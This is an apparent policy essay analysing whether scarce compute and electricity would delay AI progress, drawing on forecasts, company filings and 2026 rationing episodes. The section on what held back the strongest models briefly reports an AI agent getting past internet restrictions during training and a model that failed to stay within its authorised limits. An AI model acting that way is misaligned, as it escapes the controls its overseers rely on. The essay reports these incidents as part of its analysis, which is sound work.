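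The opposing case is that much of the progress came from better data. Beren Millidge makes it in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), noting that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares changes in model design between GPT-2 and the recent open model OLMo-2 with changes in public datasets over a similar period. In its small-scale tests, better data helped more than better model design. Patel and Han caution against concluding that the work on model design mattered little, and small tests would miss any advantage that appears only at scale.

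Developers can filter text or write better practice tasks without a larger training run, so progress from better data would probably continue through a compute slowdown. The slowdown could still affect it, because generating training text also takes computation. Epoch AI thinks that better data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter and that neither fully explains the observed gains. A reasonable central guess is therefore that half the gains depend on scale, which implies a delay of 1.9 years, though no study has measured that share.

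### Better models without larger training runs

Some models have improved without more training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-5 performs similarly to Grok 4 but used a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's models on MMLU and estimates algorithmic progress of two- to fivefold a year.

But the developers of these models were using much more compute overall. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In 2025, roughly half went to inference and half to research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. These models therefore show that capability can rise without a larger final training run, but they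 don't show that it can rise without more total compute.

Reinforcement learning is also a way of using compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the most important algorithms are those that let developers make good use of more compute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, are an example. Reinforcement learning made them effective only once the underlying models were large enough, and more reinforcement learning makes them better.

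By one estimate, the first reasoning models improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. At the fourfold annual growth in the worked example, an increase that large would take about 1.7 years. A slowdown might be hard to notice at first if it coincided with another such invention, but developers can't count on making one every two years.

Letting a model reason for longer costs money every time somebody uses it, whereas a developer pays for training once. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that progress based on inference is therefore more expensive and will slow. *The Price of Progress* supports his claim about expense, finding that much recent progress on benchmarks required costlier models.

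The price of a given capability then falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* estimates that it falls five- to tenfold a year, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. At five- to tenfold a year, a capability that costs 100 times too much for ordinary use becomes affordable in two to three years.

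However, cheaper hardware and competition cause part of the fall. Algorithms alone account for a fall of about threefold a year, and at that rate the same reduction takes just over four years. A compute shortage would therefore strengthen Ord's argument, because chips would stop getting cheaper just as models needed more of them.

### A forecast of the delay

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability to do long tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, predict how a slowdown in compute would affect it:

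1. The time horizon depends on effective training compute.
2. Developers find better algorithms by spending compute on experiments, although ideas may get harder to find. Algorithmic progress therefore settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute.
3. Both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that requires each 1% increase in effective compute to lengthen the horizon by the same percentage.
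4. The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, and halving one halves the other.

This is the fully dependent case of the worked example. Whitfill and colleagues tested the third step by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms. A tenfold increase in training compute lengthened the horizon about 2.8-fold. After they corrected for the balance of data and model size, a single slope explained about 95% of the variation within the families. The gains seemed to shrink slightly for the largest models.

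The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which imply that growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because that milestone was already due later and more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period. If gains shrink with scale, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

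The most important dependence here is that of algorithmic progress on compute, and the model effectively assumes it, because compute is its only input to algorithmic research. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of compute cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which is still close to full dependence. But the steady growth of both compute and the horizon over the same years doesn't prove that one caused the other, since the number of researchers and the quality of data were growing too.

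Time horizons also appear to be doubling faster. METR's newer figures give a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 but 131 days since 2023. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) calculated that OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, was about eight doublings short of a one-month horizon, and that these would take 4.8 years at a doubling time of 218 days. At 131 days, they would take 2.9 years from o1's release in December 2024, so a one-month horizon would arrive in late 2027, before compute slows in the forecast. The four-year delay to that milestone would disappear, but later milestones would still be delayed.

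Other forecasters expect shorter delays. METR's paper predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and that developers will partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. A forum post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, predicts that time horizons otherwise due in about 2029 or 2030 will arrive between 2030 and 2032. It then predicts a further slowdown because the buildings and equipment for a 5 GW campus would cost about $200 billion.

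A 50% horizon is also an optimistic measure of what a model can do at work. METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Ord has suggested a simple model in which an AI is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If so, the 98% horizon is about 1/34 of the 50% horizon, a gap of about five doublings. Closing it would take 1.8 years at 131 days per doubling, but 3.7 years if the growth rate halved. A slowdown would therefore delay dependable automation more than impressive demonstrations.

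### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers might make up for slower compute growth by having AI do more of their research. In the worked example, algorithms would have to improve sixfold a year instead of threefold to cancel the slowdown, which is 63% faster on a logarithmic scale. If slower compute growth had already cut algorithmic progress to 1.7-fold a year, research would have to go 3.3 times as fast to reach the same sixfold rate.

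Some economists think automated research could achieve far more than this. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which AI finds better algorithms, which make AI more productive. In the simulation, fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this growth if tasks are automated fast enough.

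The objection is that AI researchers need chips too, both to run on and to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. The paper's estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is therefore high, at 2.58, which means each can readily replace the other. If so, a large supply of AI researchers could make up for scarce compute.

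But frontier models grew over the same period, so a realistic experiment needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity fell to about zero. On that measure, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The data are too limited to show which result is right, because they consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute.

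In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives two conditions for AI progress to keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. AI must be able to do a quickly growing share of research tasks, and it must need less and less compute for each task. Recent trends exceed the first condition by a factor of about 3.5 but barely meet the second. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress could slow if that figure fell below 2.

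Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which drew each input at random from a plausible range. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an acceleration. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it provides little evidence on whether AI research could overcome a shortage of that compute.

Most of the other recent assessments are more cautious about the near term:

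- Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.
- Ho expects compute to be a strong bottleneck even after AI research is automated. He gives about a 15% chance that algorithms would then improve 100,000-fold in a year.
- Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents to a problem produces more and more repetition.
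- Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow an acceleration without stopping it.

There are few direct measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of a language model by 1%. AI companies report that AI speeds up their research, but each uses different statistics. Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it publishes only the totals. People also define "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways, which causes confusion, as Whitfill and Tom Cunningham note in a post for METR (2026).

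None of these measurements shows how much AI now speeds up algorithmic progress, which is the figure the worked example requires. A 63% increase is much less than an intelligence explosion, and AI assistance could plausibly provide it by 2030. However, AI systems doing the research would need inference compute, which already takes about half of OpenAI's total, and a compute slowdown would limit that too.

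### Delays and the spread of forecasts

A delay of one to three years is small compared with the disagreement about when very capable AI will arrive. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, projected superintelligence in 2027, while the essay *Situational Awareness* projected it by the end of the decade. Ajeya Cotra's model originally gave a median date of around 2050 for artificial general intelligence, and her most recent estimate is probably in the 2030s, according to Ho. That revision is several times as long as the 1.9-year delay. One critic thought Cotra's date had been more than a decade too late because she underestimated algorithmic progress.

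The delay also depends on which forecast is right. If a capability tier is due at the start of 2028, even halving compute growth from 2027 delays it by only five months to a year. If it is due in 2035 and the slowdown lasts, the delay is three to eight years. Slower compute growth would therefore give governments little extra time to prepare if the earliest forecasts are right.

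## What scarce power does to capabilities sold through the cloud

A shortage of power delays the wide sale of a new AI capability more than its development. The capability exists once a developer has trained a model with it, but it becomes widely available only when the developer can run that model for everyone who wants it, at a price they will pay. Training and running models often use the same chips and power, so each developer has to decide which to prioritize.

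### How developers divide their power

OpenAI's finance chief reports that the company had 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025. If that split still held at the end of the year, each had about 0.95 GW. Final training runs usually take less than a quarter of research compute, so they would have used under 0.24 GW on average.

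OpenAI can't move all of this capacity freely between uses. Friar says the company trains frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper machines.

Outside forecasts that Epoch AI collected in May 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of the year. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim reports that OpenAI told investors it plans to have 30 GW by 2030. If that means the end of 2030, OpenAI is planning for its power to grow more slowly, by about 1.7-fold a year from 2025, compared with threefold in each of the two years before.

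Anthropic's prospectus for its planned IPO shows one developer's choices in more detail. The proportions below are based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Use of Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Free access, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 51% | 66% |

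These are shares of spending, which may differ from shares of power because some chips cost more to rent than others. But the share of compute that went to paying customers clearly fell, even though Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two periods. The company says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so it could have sold more by doing less research.

### How many agents a gigawatt can run

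Epoch AI estimates that a chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds, which is 10,000 joules for a 1,000-watt oven. A 1 GW site could therefore answer at least 100,000 queries a second, or 8.6 billion a day. By the same calculation, the 0.95 GW that OpenAI probably used for inference at the end of 2025 could power at least eight answers a day for each of its roughly one billion users.

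Agents need far more, because they work for hours instead of answering one question. The next table assumes that an agent writes 50 tokens a second continuously, and that 833 MW of a 1 GW site reaches the computing equipment. The first row uses Tkachenko's figure for Llama 65B. The others are calculated for Nvidia's GB200 at 10% utilisation, with two operations per active parameter for each token.

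| Model | Energy per token | IT power per agent | Agents on a 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | 4 J | 200 W | 4 million |
| 100 billion active parameters | 0.8 J | 42 W | 20 million |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 8 J | 420 W | 2 million |

These figures leave out the energy agents use to read documents and their own earlier work. Including it could reduce the figures several-fold. They also measure hours of activity, which may produce little of value if the agent often fails.

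Energy per task falls as models and hardware improve. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency. Friar (2026) reports in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that Jalapeño, an inference chip OpenAI designed, delivered more output per kilowatt than the commercial systems it was compared with in a public benchmark, and that GPT-5.6 Sol set a record on a coding index with 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. Both of these claims are OpenAI's own.

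If better algorithms cut the energy needed for a given task to a third each year and hardware efficiency rises by 40% a year, the same power supports 4.2 times as many agents each year. Suppose a developer can at first run only one copy of a new model for every 100 that customers want. The following table shows how long it would take to meet that demand if it stayed constant.

| Growth in power for serving | Time to meet demand |
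|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 2.2 years |
| 1.56-fold a year (grid, on-site plants and demand response) | 2.5 years |
| 1.24-fold a year (grid only) | 2.8 years |
| None | 3.2 years |

With the supply estimated earlier, scarce power would delay wide availability by about three to seven months. If supply froze completely, the delay would be a year, and the developer would have to replace working chips to keep getting more from the same power.

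Friar expects cheaper AI to make more uses worthwhile and so increase total consumption, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Customers also tend to want the newest model, which has had the least time to become cheap. Shortages can therefore persist for years even while the energy needed for each task falls quickly.

### Rationing in 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic made its subscribers' five-hour usage allowances run out faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 am Pacific time, citing "growing demand", according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that an Anthropic employee said about 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before, compared with around 2% of those on the most expensive plan. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) blamed usage limits and outages on server capacity that had not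 kept up with demand. The same month, GitHub stopped accepting new customers for its Copilot coding assistant, according to LongYield's *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (2026).

In May, Anthropic lifted the peak-hour restriction on its coding product and doubled its five-hour limits. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, it could do so because it had rented all of Colossus 1, which gave it more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month. Like Anthropic's other rentals, the deal doesn't show whether chips or power were harder to get.

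Prices rose too, mainly for developers. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% during the year, and named demand from Anthropic and OpenAI as the likely cause. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute in the third quarter on short-term contracts, which cost it "significantly more" than long-term ones. Anthropic expects to buy more of this capacity in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

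None of these companies publicly blamed electricity alone. Anthropic's prospectus lists both delayed power connections and chip shortages among its risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, but listing a risk doesn't show that it has happened. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply it and compete with it, might put their own needs first, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

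Poor forecasting explains at least part of the shortage. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Ordering enough compute for that growth in early 2025 would have been an enormous financial risk. Slow grid connections make underestimates harder to correct, because developers can't quickly build more capacity.

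### Whether scarcity could keep models below legal thresholds

Three laws impose duties on AI developers based on the compute used to train their models. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and takes effect in January 2027.

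The next table shows how easily a developer can cross these lines. It assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, and the last column assumes GB200 chips.

| Threshold | Time at a site with 1.4 million H100-equivalents | IT power needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 5 hours | 2.4 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York) | 2 days | 24 MW |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had almost 80 times the power listed in the bottom row. No plausible shortage would keep a leading developer below these thresholds, although a shortage might slow a university or a small company.

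Better algorithms are much more likely to keep a capable model below the regulatory compute thresholds. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take only 10^25 in about two years. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, just under the European threshold of 10^25, though later training may have pushed its total above that. Scarce compute would give developers more reason to look for such savings.

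Safety frameworks that measure capability avoid this problem, and scarcity has not stopped models from approaching the frameworks' thresholds. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. In the same filing, the company said it has always been short of compute.

Scarce power also offers little protection against misuse. At 200 watts each, 1,000 agents need 200 kilowatts of IT power, a tiny fraction of the power at any large site. A group that wanted to use a dangerous cyber capability could do serious damage with 1,000 agents, long before the developer could serve the general public.

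### What held back the strongest models in 2026

OpenAI delayed or restricted its strongest models in 2026 because of safety and security concerns, and more electricity would not have sped up their release. In August it paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

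In September an OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during a training run. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters.

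GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, did go on sale. But OpenAI had rated it "Critical" in cybersecurity, so the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. OpenAI has chosen not to sell those abilities more widely, though it presumably has enough electricity to do so.

The August pauses lasted weeks, well short of the one-year standard, and the later restrictions could last much longer. They also depend on decisions that a company can reverse. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic has committed to allowing outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow the frontier on its own. A competitor that did not pause could reach the same tier first, so one developer's pause certainly delays its own model but may hardly delay the capability.

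### Lead times for laws and power

Any delay from scarce power helps a government only if it can finish something in that time. The next table compares how long recent laws took with the lead times for computing capacity and grid equipment.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| California's law, from introduction to effect | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act, from introduction to effect | 1.8 years |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to duties for general-purpose models | 4.3 years |
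| Anthropic's usual advance booking of compute | 1–1.5 years |
| Large transformers | 3–4 years |
| American power plant, from connection request to opening | 5 years (median) |
| New American transmission line | More than 10 years |

Under the earlier estimates, training compute would be 7 to 14 months behind its previous growth path at the end of 2030. That delay might give a legislature as quick as California's enough time to act, but the EU would need several times as long.

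Grid rules also take time to change. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform how they connect data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Even if the operators change their rules quickly, most new lines and transformers will arrive after 2030.

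### The case for planning as if there were no physical brake

A government that expects a power shortage to slow AI could be caught unprepared. Crossing a legal threshold takes little power, serious misuse takes even less, and Anthropic kept using most of its compute for research while its customers faced limits. Any slowdown would also have the least effect on the nearest capability tiers, which governments have the least time to prepare for. Officials who prepare for a tier that arrives a year late lose some money and effort, but if they wait and it arrives on time, the first models may go on sale without adequate rules.

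The opposing argument is that early rules can be bad ones. A law written in 2026 for the models expected in 2028 may use the wrong tests or thresholds, and another year of evidence would improve it. This is a good reason to make rules easy to update, but a weak reason to delay security standards or incident reporting, which governments will need whatever the models look like.

Employment policy is different because it depends on how many people and companies can afford to use AI. A capability that only a few thousand customers can use will not replace many workers. Governments can reasonably expect scarce power to give them a few more months to prepare, and they should watch prices and usage limits as well as test scores.

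### The case for using energy permits as a lever

Some people who want more public control over AI see energy permits as a promising tool. Governments can already grant or refuse them. Gigawatt sites are easy to see from space and have few owners, and the Texas governor showed that a single order can stop new connections across most of a large state. Local opposition can have a similar effect. Raimonde reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that Oracle declared force majeure in September 2026 over its contested New Mexico campus, which is intended for OpenAI, claiming that events beyond its control had prevented it from meeting its obligations.

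Refusing permits works slowly, though, because existing sites keep running. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) count $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that a party can end. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Refusing permits now would therefore affect Anthropic mostly after that date.

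Permits are also a poor way to stop a particular capability. An energy regulator controls how much power a site draws, but the site's owner decides whether to use that power to train models or serve customers. If developers protected their research, as Anthropic appears to have done, a permit freeze would raise prices and tighten usage limits long before it prevented a frontier training run. Developers could also build in another state or country.

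Attaching conditions to new permits would be more practical. Anthropic has already pledged to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to use less power at peak times, though it is still working out how to apply these promises to the sites it leases. Regulators could make such promises binding on every large developer. With authority from legislators, they could also require operators to report who rents their computing capacity and when a customer begins a very large training run. This would not slow AI much, but governments would learn earlier which developers might be about to reach a new capability tier.
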